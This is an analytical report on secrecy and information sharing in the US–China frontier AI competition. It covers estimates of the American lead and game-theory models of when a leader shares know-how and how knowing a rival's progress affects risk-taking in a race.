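# Secrecy and Information Sharing in the US–China Competition over Frontier AI

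## What the two countries can share or hide, and who is ahead

Almost all the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as frontier AI, are in the United States and China. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. Their best-known products are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write software, solve mathematical problems or carry out long tasks on a computer. Both governments expect these systems to matter for economic growth and military power, and each worries about what the other would do with a large advantage.

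Information shapes this competition, as do money, chips and electricity. A developer that finds a better way to train a model can publish the method, sell the result or keep quiet, and its government can encourage or forbid any of these. At the end of 2026, the United States is the leader, meaning its developers have the more capable AI, and China is the laggard. Analysts usually measure the lead as the number of months the laggard needs to reach the leader's present level.

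### Four kinds of information

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build better AI from a given stock of chips, such as model architectures, training recipes and ways of preparing data. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, illustrates this kind of knowledge. The company credits original architecture for K3's performance, and *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) lists the ingredients, including a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) and a modified form of attention (the mechanism that relates one part of a text to another). A researcher can explain such an idea at a whiteboard, and a rival that learns it can apply it to its own chips and skip the failed experiments that led to it. The laggard usually has more to gain, though a laggard with few chips also has good reason to discover efficiencies that the leader would want. These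 secrets are hard to keep because researchers change jobs and talk to friends, and even a hint that some approach works can save a competitor months.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. A laggard that obtained the leader's weights would immediately have the leader's present abilities without paying for the training, but it would not have the recipe for the next model. The leader would gain much less from a weaker model's weights. The large size of the weights makes them somewhat easier to protect. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), which makes a 2.8-terabyte file at one byte per parameter. Nobody can memorize that much data, so a thief has to move it over a network or carry it out on a drive, and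 a careful company can monitor both. But the weights have to sit on the machines that serve customers, and one successful copy is enough. Theft is a concern only for developers who want to keep their weights private. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their weights, though their training methods may stay secret.

Knowledge of progress means knowing how far a project has got, but not how it got there. It is less clear who gains when this knowledge passes from one country to the other. A rival that learns it is far behind might give up, hurry, ask for a deal or try to sabotage the project, while a rival that learns it is close might relax or sprint. Public releases reveal part of a company's progress, because anyone can test a released model and learn the minimum the company is capable of. The company can hide what it is running internally for some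 time, although many employees know about it and a large data center is difficult to conceal.

Safety findings are knowledge of how AI systems fail and how to prevent it, such as tests for dangerous abilities and methods for stopping a model from helping criminals. Both countries can gain from sharing them, since an accident or a misused model in one can hurt people in the other. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that this Chinese open-weight model never refused to help on ten tasks that involved writing software exploits, and that it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested. Better safeguards at Z.ai would therefore protect Americans too, but only partly, because users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. Safety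 findings leak about as easily as algorithmic secrets, but there is usually less reason to withhold them. There is more reason to withhold a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, which is useful to attackers until someone fixes it, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, which also makes it a better product or a better weapon.

### Why chips are different

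AI chips are physical goods, so customs officers can stop them at a border and inspectors can count them. They also use so much electricity that the industry now describes data centers by their power supply. A chip sent to China is unavailable to American data centers, whereas the United States keeps any idea it shares. A government can also cancel next year's chip shipments, but it cannot take back knowledge that foreign engineers already have.

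Both governments have used this power to withhold. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* recounts that when the United States loosened the rules to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing instructed its agents in January 2026 to block the imports, and that in April the US Commerce Secretary confirmed Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China. Sales figures leave out smuggled chips, so the count is imperfect.

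The US leads China by much more in chips than in models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage in computing capacity at nine to one and considers it more important than a research lead of a few months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar point about total capacity. Among individual companies, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

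Ideas and chips partly substitute for each other. A training method that reaches the same result with half the chips is worth roughly as much, for that task, as doubling the number of chips. So export controls make algorithmic secrets more valuable to the side short of chips and give it more reason to invent, buy or steal them.

### How long is the American lead?

A common estimate of the American lead over China is seven months. McGuire, Duffy and colleagues use that figure in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of forecasts from the Council on Foreign Relations, and credit export controls with helping to create the lead. It matches the average gap that Epoch AI calculated for the period from 2023 to the end of 2025, when the gap ranged from four months to 14. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single index. For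 each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and calculates how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023. RAND predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but by December none had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, on Epoch AI's index.

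CAISI's estimates for 2026 run from six to eight months. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted these values to results in five fields, from cybersecurity to mathematics, and gave each field equal weight. On the resulting scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which means that on a task DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The closest American match to DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, then about eight months old. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed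 like GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity the lag was only about four. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result for open-weight models in that field: four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*.

Kimi K3 still trails the best American models on harder tests, though some observers concluded when it appeared that the American lead had gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in tests of front-end coding, the code for the visible part of a website. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. But on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, K3 solved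 about 39% while some American models came close to 90%, as The Decoder reported. In the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi guessed an overall lag of six months, and at least four.

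The figures for autumn are less reliable. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, and EconoTimes reports that it took 93 days to match a level previously associated with one proprietary American model, which may not have been the best. 佘 wrote in October that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to three on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but EconoTimes reported in December that it was still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. A strong American release in the weeks between could have widened the gap again, so both may have been right when written, but neither is strong evidence. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months.

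These estimates suggest that released American models are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese models, and the spread between the estimates has identifiable causes. Seven months is still a reasonable single figure, but CAISI's last overall comparison predates Kimi K3 and the autumn's American releases.

Much of the disagreement over how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from the choice of benchmark. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI, which included private tests, put it eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, the model scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models in general were four to six months behind on public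 tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. Some public tests are also too easy to separate the best models, which helps explain how China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) could report a gap of only about 3 percent, a figure that can't be converted into months.

The measured lag also depends on release dates. It falls on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows daily until the next one. GLM-5.2 was six months behind at its release in June and seven months behind a month later, just before Kimi K3 came out, although neither country's researchers had become better or worse. As thezvi put it, "the months are denser now," and when progress speeds up, a shorter lag can mean a larger difference in ability.

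Finally, laboratories have models that they have not released to the public. CAISI's July report includes Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 57, against 41 for the best publicly available American model and 21 for China's GLM-5.2. Outsiders who compared only public models would have seen a gap of 20 points instead of 36. Public estimates therefore do not measure the true lead. It is not necessarily longer than they suggest, because Chinese laboratories may also hold models back.

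In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how far behind China would be if American companies slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capability from capability that comes from smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A US slowdown would also slow China if most Chinese progress were derived from American models, but it would shrink the American lead if most of that progress were homegrown.

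### Companies hold most of the information

Companies hold most of the knowledge described above, not the two governments. Adam Segal writes in the Council on Foreign Relations collection that even in China, private firms are the main engines of the AI economy, with varying mixes of government support and company initiative. A state can restrict what its companies export or publish, demand information from them, or steal it from foreign ones. CAISI's work depends partly on companies' cooperation. It tested American models in versions that the public cannot get, with some safeguards switched off. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and needed no such help.

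A company's interests overlap with its government's but are not identical. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by July, on 2025 revenue of $105 million. Such a company has strong reason to advertise its progress, even if Beijing would prefer to keep that progress from rivals. American firms want foreign customers, but any customer who can use a model can also study it. A company whose weights are stolen bears the commercial loss, but the damage to its country's strategic position falls mostly on others, so left to itself it will probably protect its weights less than its government would like.

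This makes motives hard for outsiders to judge. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls the spread of Chinese open-weight models a deliberate state strategy, backed by policy and capital. A release can serve such a strategy and also be a young company's cheapest way to win users. "China shares" and "America withholds" are shorthand for outcomes that company managers and government officials produced together, sometimes with conflicting aims.

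### One race or several

Many specialists think "race", the word American officials often use for this competition, is misleading. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan says that American laboratories aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do essentially any mental work a human can. He calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, likewise describes American money as concentrated on large frontier models and Chinese effort as focused on open development and rapid deployment. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations compares the contest to a decathlon.

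CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* adds that each country relies on the other. American companies such as Airbnb use Chinese open-weight models, and 286 Chinese companies are listed on American stock exchanges. It also questions whether China is ahead in using AI, since surveys conflict. One found that 83% of Chinese organizations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, while Microsoft estimated that 15% of working-age people in China used it, compared with 26% in the United States.

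The case against the word "race" is weaker if frontier AI could bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on the other state. Even a government that wanted only better factories would then have to care who got there first. David Edelman, Chan's fellow guest, expects no sudden change when AGI arrives and thinks power lies in spreading the technology through an economy. Fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations disagree about this. Chris McGuire thinks a period of very rapid, transformative progress may be starting, while Michael Horowitz considers superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, unlikely. Almost any technical help to the rival is dangerous for the leader if McGuire is right, but if Horowitz is right, the two countries could trade a good deal of knowledge and both benefit.

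## Formal models of sharing know-how: when the leader gives and when the laggard gains

Game theorists, who study how each side's best choice depends on the other's, have found conditions under which a leader should give its rival technical knowledge, even though this makes the rival stronger. They invent the numbers in their models, so the results cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do. But the models help identify which facts matter, such as the size of the lead, the harm from accidents and the value of coming first.

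*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this choice for AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. The paper takes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for the bargain it proposes.

### The bargain

In the model, two states move through a sequence of AI discoveries, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with a fixed probability, and it can also cause an accident that hurts both states equally. One of the discoveries in the sequence is transformative AI, a breakthrough large enough to end the contest. Nobody knows which one it is, but every discovery that extends the frontier has the same chance of being transformative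 AI. In every period after that breakthrough, the state that reached it first receives a prize and the other suffers a loss.

Each ordinary discovery also yields a fixed benefit per period. The leader keeps all of it unless the other state knows the discovery too, in which case they split it equally. The leader therefore gives up half of that benefit when it shares a discovery.

Without an agreement, the states usually race. Either both do research until one reaches transformative AI (a perpetual race), or the one that falls too far behind gives up for good (a limited race).

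Under the agreement, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard does no research. When the leader reaches transformative AI, it keeps that last discovery. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, both go back to racing permanently. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement could go by date, with the leader handing over all its research up to some cutoff.

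The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, but gives up any chance of winning. It also suffers fewer accidents, because only the leader still tries untested things and the discoveries the laggard receives have already worked for the leader. The leader is certain to win and has fewer accidents too, but gives up half the income from each discovery it shares.

### A case with numbers

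Stafford and Trager illustrate the model with a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that a gain next period counts for 95% of the same gain now. An income of 1 per period, starting next period and lasting forever, is then worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 today. The other numbers are:

- a 0.4 chance of a discovery in each period of research
- a 0.1 chance that a frontier discovery is transformative AI
- an expected accident cost of 0.25 per period, to each state, for every state doing research
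- a benefit of 0.9 per period from each advance
- a prize of 1 per period for winning and a cost of 4 per period for losing.

A laggard so far behind that it has no hope of winning still expects to earn 0.4 × 0.45 × 19 = 3.42 per period from its research, against a cost of 1.25 for the work and its own accidents. It will keep going, so the leader cannot wait for it to drop out.

Under the agreement, the laggard receives knowledge worth about 3.08 per period, slightly less than it could discover for itself, but it saves the 1.25. It is therefore about 0.9 per period better off, ignoring its chance of overtaking the leader. Whether it should accept depends on how much that chance is worth, which depends on the gap between the two.

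Solving the game with these numbers reproduces the choices that Stafford and Trager report and shows how strongly each side prefers its choices. The values below are expected future gains minus losses, excluding income from what each state already knows. The leader's values are for the moment just after it has made a discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard: agreement / race | Leader: share / refuse | Result |
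|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 / 1.7 | 43.9 / 40.8 | Laggard refuses |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 / −4.7 | 43.9 / 43.1 | Both agree |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 / −8.2 | 43.9 / 44.4 | Leader refuses |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give it up. At 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries. Both agree only at a gap of 2, which is why Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. This agreement is fragile because the leader prefers sharing by less than 2%. If the benefit of each advance rises from 0.9 to 1.1, there is no gap at which both would accept.

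Higher stakes can make agreement easier. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard accepts at any gap because it has less to fear from defeat. But the leader also has less to fear, and since fear of losing is its reason to share in this model, it refuses at any gap.

### When a large gap ends the race

The model also produces the opposite result, in which a big enough lead prevents a race. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect, and it depends mainly on how much ordinary advances are worth. If they are worth little, a distant laggard does research only to win, so it quits once winning is unlikely, and the leader shares nothing. If they are worth somewhat more, the distant laggard would keep going, but the leader may still share knowledge with it in exchange for stopping, because the leader wants to avoid the accidents.

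With the other numbers held as above, one can solve for where these outcomes begin and end:

- Below a benefit of about 0.33 per advance, a distant laggard quits without being given anything.
- Between 0.33 and 0.5, the leader shares even with a distant laggard.
- Between 0.5 and about 1.03, only a middling gap allows an agreement.
- Above that, the states race at every gap.

More generally, Stafford and Trager find that the Goldilocks effect appears when discoveries come quickly, ordinary advances have moderate value, any one discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and the difference between winning and losing is large. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Stafford and Trager derived them partly by numerical computation, whereas they proved the Hopeless Laggard result.

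Whether a longer American lead would calm the competition depends partly on how useful AI is before it becomes transformative. AI already looks useful enough that China would probably still have good reason to do research even if it had no hope of reaching transformative AI first. This is a reason to doubt that the United States could get far enough ahead for China to give up.

### Why cash does not work as well

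The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway, and no court can make it pay the money back.

Regular payments have a different problem, which is that the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still. As the gap grows, a race threatens the leader less, so the most it would pay keeps falling. If the laggard would eventually be too far behind to bother racing, the leader could then stop paying. The laggard expects this and would rather start racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects that too, and stops paying even earlier. Because both sides reason backward in this way, they never make the agreement.

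Sharing knowledge avoids this because the laggard keeps pace and could resume the race at any time. Its threat to do so doesn't weaken, so the leader always has a reason to keep its word.

Cash does work in some versions of the model. If discoveries are rare, the payments last so long that their eventual end hardly matters, and in some cases only cash works. Sharing works better when ordinary progress is fast but transformative AI is far off.

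Stafford and Trager mention one more kind of payment, which is to let the laggard use the leader's systems without learning how they work. American companies could do this by selling China access to their models over the internet. But a laggard that depended on such access would fall behind in know-how, and the leader could cut it off, so this would seem to have the same weakness as cash. (It would also give the laggard outputs to train on, which the model leaves out.)

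### If the two sides can cheat

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions. In each, one side cannot observe the other's compliance at all.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret, but it cannot profit from its discoveries until it goes public, and an accident would reveal the research. Some agreements collapse because the laggard would accept the leader's knowledge while trying to overtake it. Others survive if transformative AI is many periods away, or if accidents are likely or harmful, because the laggard would then lose more from secret research than the chance of winning is worth.

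In the second case, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard cannot demand one each time the leader makes a new one. The leader instead hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This also works for some parameter values, but a long run of failures can end the sharing, because the leader may have nothing left that the laggard lacks, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or dishonest.

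These results suggest that poor monitoring is less of an obstacle than one might expect. They don't show that the United States and China could do without monitoring, because Stafford and Trager tested each problem separately and the two governments would face both at once. Stafford and Trager expect real agreements to need some ability to detect large-scale cheating.

### How far this fits the United States and China

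Some of the assumptions are reasonable. Progress in AI is uncertain, nobody knows how many discoveries away a transformative system is, and accidents or misuse can cross borders. The leader's advantage is a matter of months. In the numerical case, the leader expects to need ten more discoveries and the workable gap is two, or a fifth of the distance. If an American lead of seven months were that fifth, transformative AI would be about three years away. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because the other numbers have no such basis.

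The laggard's promise is the hardest part to imagine. China would have to stop its companies from pursuing the most advanced AI in return for knowledge that is always somewhat out of date. Stafford and Trager would allow research in related areas, as the nuclear treaty allows civilian reactors. But a better training method improves both a factory assistant and a cyberweapon, so it is difficult to say which research would be allowed.

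Kyle Chan thinks China is not focused on artificial general intelligence. If he is right, China should be more willing to concede the race in exchange for shared know-how, because a government that mainly wants useful applications gives up less by conceding. But China would also be less of a threat, so the leader would have less reason to share.

The model also assumes that knowledge passes to the laggard only when the leader chooses to share it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a later model of a leader and a follower, includes algorithmic diffusion, through which the follower learns from the frontier until it overtakes the leader. A laggard that can learn much of what it wants by hiring researchers or studying the leader's products will concede less for an agreement. Any leakage therefore reduces what the leader can get in exchange for its knowledge.

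The model also leaves out chips. In it, both states do research equally fast and benefit equally from knowledge they both have. China has roughly a ninth of US computing capacity, by Parrack's estimate, so it would gain less than the United States from some methods, though efficient methods could be worth more to it. Stafford and Trager leave out sabotage and war as well, and name both as subjects for future work.

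Restraint may not require sharing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. When the danger is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard races throughout, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond safety and then pauses until either safety or the laggard catches up.

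In one respect, the laggard does better here than under the sharing agreement, because it can catch up and does not have to stop. The firms share no knowledge. But if the danger is low, they race, and at intermediate levels of danger either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their leader slows down because it fears a disaster, whereas Stafford and Trager's leader shares partly because it fears losing. Someone testing the two models would therefore look for different evidence about what American officials fear.

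### When shared technology pays for weapons

Knowledge that makes a rival more productive also increases the number of weapons it can build. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* with a "guns versus butter" model, in which each country divides its resources between arms and consumer goods. Technology in the model is dual-use, meaning that it makes a country better at producing both.

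With probability σ there is peace, and each country consumes what it made. Otherwise there is conflict, and the countries divide all the consumer goods in proportion to their arms. If country *i* makes Gᵢ guns and Xᵢ butter, its expected payoff is

Uᵢ = σXᵢ + (1 − σ) × [Gᵢ / (G₁ + G₂)] × (X₁ + X₂).

Before they arm, the leader decides whether to offer its technology and the laggard decides whether to accept.

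The laggard always gains from better technology, because it can make more of everything, and this outweighs the harm from the leader arming more in response. The leader may gain or lose, since a richer laggard produces more goods that the leader might capture but also buys more arms. If the laggard is poor enough, it puts everything it has into arms. Any extra output from a small improvement in its technology then also goes into arms, and the leader loses.

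This happens when the laggard's technology is below (1 − σ)/(3 + σ) of the leader's. The threshold is one third if conflict is certain and one seventh if peace and conflict are equally likely.

A large transfer can still be worthwhile for the leader, because it can lift the laggard past the point where it spends everything on arms. In the model, if the laggard can fully absorb the leader's technology, the leader blocks the transfer only when the laggard starts below a certain fraction of the leader's level. That fraction is an eighth if conflict is certain and about a twentieth if peace and conflict are equally likely. The leader blocks more often if the laggard can absorb less. Countries that are far behind may therefore stay in what Camacho and colleagues call a low-technology trap.

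In both this model and Stafford and Trager's, the leader refuses to share when the gap is wide, but for nearly opposite reasons. In Stafford and Trager's, a distant laggard is too weak to be worth making a deal with, whereas in this one the leader wants to keep the laggard weak. The laggard's choice also differs, because in this model it gets the technology without conditions and has no reason to refuse. A Chinese government should be eager for unconditional help and much more cautious about help that requires it to stop its own research.

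Taken literally, the thresholds imply that the United States should be willing to share with China, which is not nearly as far behind as an eighth. I would not put much weight on this.

In the basic model, two countries that can both afford consumer goods arm equally and are equally powerful, even if one has much better technology. The leader therefore has no military advantage to lose, though losing one is what worries American officials. Camacho and colleagues also note that if extra investment in consumer goods yields sharply diminishing returns, the leader can lose from any improvement in the laggard's technology, however small the technology gap.

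### A test on patents

Camacho and colleagues tested their predictions on patents that inventors from one country filed in another between 1995 and 2018, using 62,176 observations. They counted countries in the top half of the world's patent ranking as leaders and the rest as laggards, and used economic sanctions as a sign of possible conflict. Their statistical model controls for lasting features of each country pair, anything that affects a whole country in a given year, trade agreements, and patent treaties.

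Sanctions alone had no clear effect. But where a leader and a laggard had sanctions between them, fewer patents flowed to the laggard when the technological distance was larger (coefficient −0.096, standard error 0.018). More flowed when the laggard had more patents of its own, used here as a measure of its ability to absorb technology (coefficient 0.232, standard error 0.045). Because both measures are logarithms, doubling the distance goes with about 6% fewer patents flowing to the laggard, and doubling the laggard's own patents goes with about 17% more.

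The results mostly held under other definitions of sanctions and of leaders, but the estimate for distance depends heavily on the specification. Without the laggard's own patents in the model, it was only −0.012 and barely significant. The effect of absorptive capacity was no longer statistically significant when the comparison was limited to the top and bottom quarters of countries.

The larger difficulty in applying the test to the United States and China is that China counts as a leader. It is among the top ten inventors in one of the checks, so American patents filed there fall into the comparison group. Patents are also an odd measure of the knowledge at issue in frontier AI, because they are public and the most valuable training methods are secret. Companies also often file patents abroad to protect their sales there. The test supports the general idea that conflict and distance together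 discourage transfers, but it provides little evidence about this pair of countries.

### Why a laggard might publish

In both models of sharing, technology flows only from the leader to the laggard. Stafford and Trager treat knowledge as a single sequence of steps, so the laggard knows nothing that the leader doesn't. Real research follows many paths, so a laggard can find things the leader has missed and may choose to give them away, even to the leader.

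One reason is that it has little lead to lose. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, worked this out for companies racing for a patent. A patent office grants protection only for something new, so a company that is behind can publish its partial results and thereby shrink or block the leader's patent. Suppose the patent is worth x, publication leaves a fraction s of that value, and the laggard has a probability p of overtaking the leader. Publication also opens part of the market to everyone, and the laggard expects to earn v there. It should publish if

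v > p(1 − s)x.

The right-hand side is the laggard's expected loss from lowering the value of a patent it might have won. If the patent is worth 100 and publication halves its value, a laggard with a 10% chance of winning should publish for any gain above 5, while one with a 40% chance would need a gain above 20.

Lichtman and colleagues doubted that this would happen often. American patent law at the time favored the first inventor and gave laggards few chances to interfere, usually while they could still win. A laggard might also threaten to publish unless the leader gave it a cheap license. Gideon Parchomovsky, the legal scholar whose argument they were developing, thought such deals unlikely, because a leader that made one with one competitor would attract threats from others.

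AI companies do not depend on a patent office in this way, but the inequality still describes a choice they face. If a company has little chance of building the best model, it loses little by making good models cheap for everyone. Customers with a good free model will pay less for a slightly better one, so publication also leaves the leader less money for its next model. And with several Chinese developers competing for users, an American company could hardly pay all of them not to publish.

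Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, add that publication can prolong a race. After one company publishes, any invention has to be better to count as new, so even a company that wants the patent for itself may publish. A laggard could use the extra time to catch up. This argument applies less well to AI. Free models raise the standard that a paid model has to meet, but the leader can still sell its model in the meantime and may respond by going faster.

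In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) gives further reasons to share that do not involve hurting anyone. A company can profit from a free idea if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. For example, a software firm may give its program away and sell support for it, and a company that rents out computing power can gain from a free model that customers need computers to run. Openness also helps with hiring, because researchers like to publish to build their reputations. Outsiders may find faults and contribute improvements.

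Leaders have these motives too, including attracting good researchers and getting free improvements, but they have more to lose by publishing. A leader may also publish to persuade laggards to quit, a strategy that Lichtman and colleagues show can benefit it.

### What openness costs the giver, and everyone else

The United States' advantage in chips makes publication riskier for China than the patent models suggest. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, access to computing power and data decides who is ahead. A Chinese company that publishes an efficient training method gives it to American companies that can run it on far more chips. Publishing weights is safer in this respect, because it attracts users and puts pressure on the leader's prices without fully revealing how the model was trained. For the same reason, openness is somewhat less dangerous for the United States,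 which would keep its chips even if it lost its algorithmic secrets.

Bostrom's main concern is that openness could reduce safety by bringing competitors closer together, since a leader with rivals close behind may be unable to pause. He gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months to build and test after the rest of a system is ready. A developer less than six months ahead would have to choose between adding the measure and staying first. A developer with a small lead could face the same choice if a safety measure made its system slower or less capable.

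The usual estimate of the American lead, seven months, would just about allow such a pause, but may be the wrong one to use. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. The second could be shorter, because a follower whose computing power is growing might cover the distance faster than the leader did.

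The effect of publishing also depends on which country does it. If the United States shares its methods, its lead over China shrinks. If China publishes, its distance from the leader need not change much, but developers in other countries catch up, which leaves more developers to coordinate with. Bostrom warns that in a large enough group, at least one is likely to proceed without adequate safeguards. Shared code can also spread the same faults to different developers' systems, so that they fail in the same way.

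He is more favorable to sharing safety techniques, which he considers clearly good as long as it does not reveal too much else. He also thinks openness could build goodwill. If each side expects to benefit even when the other wins, it has less reason to cut corners.

That expectation requires a lasting promise. Bostrom notes that a developer can be open in the early years, when its results would spread anyway, and close up when the stakes rise. This avoids much of the danger, but it also means that early openness does not guarantee later sharing. Under the patent inequality, a laggard has the same reason to change course, because it gives up more by publishing as its chance of winning improves.

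## Formal models of revealing progress: what a rival does when it learns how far you are

Progress disclosure shows a rival what a company can do, but not how to copy it. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) gives Samsung's video of a working folding phone and SpaceX's launches as examples. Unlike shared know-how, progress disclosure changes only what the rival believes, so its effect depends on how the rival reacts. Most models leave out the help a rival gets from just learning that something is possible.

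### Why knowing the rival's strength can add danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team randomly receives a capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the outcome depends on capability rather than on how much safety each team gives up.

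Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore holds back as long as

s ≤ Δ/e.

This is also the most safety the leader can choose without giving up its lead. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it runs a 70% risk of disaster.

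If each team knows only its own capability x, its safety is x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If the teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same level, μ/(2e), again up to 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Importance of capability μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both |
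|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to it, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would achieve it. American and Chinese developers now constantly test their models against each other's, so the last two columns are the relevant ones.

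Knowing the rival's capability usually raises the risk in those columns. When teams know only their own strength, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When they know each other's strength, a strong leader also becomes reckless if another strong team is right behind it, which happens more often than both teams being weak. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, the leader can take more precautions for any given lead, and knowing both capabilities reduces the risk.

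### Decisive races

A race in which the higher score always wins leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption and made the players two states developing a dangerous military technology. They kept the choice between safety and speed, but made the probability that state *i* wins

Pᵢ = exp(mkᵢ) / [exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)],

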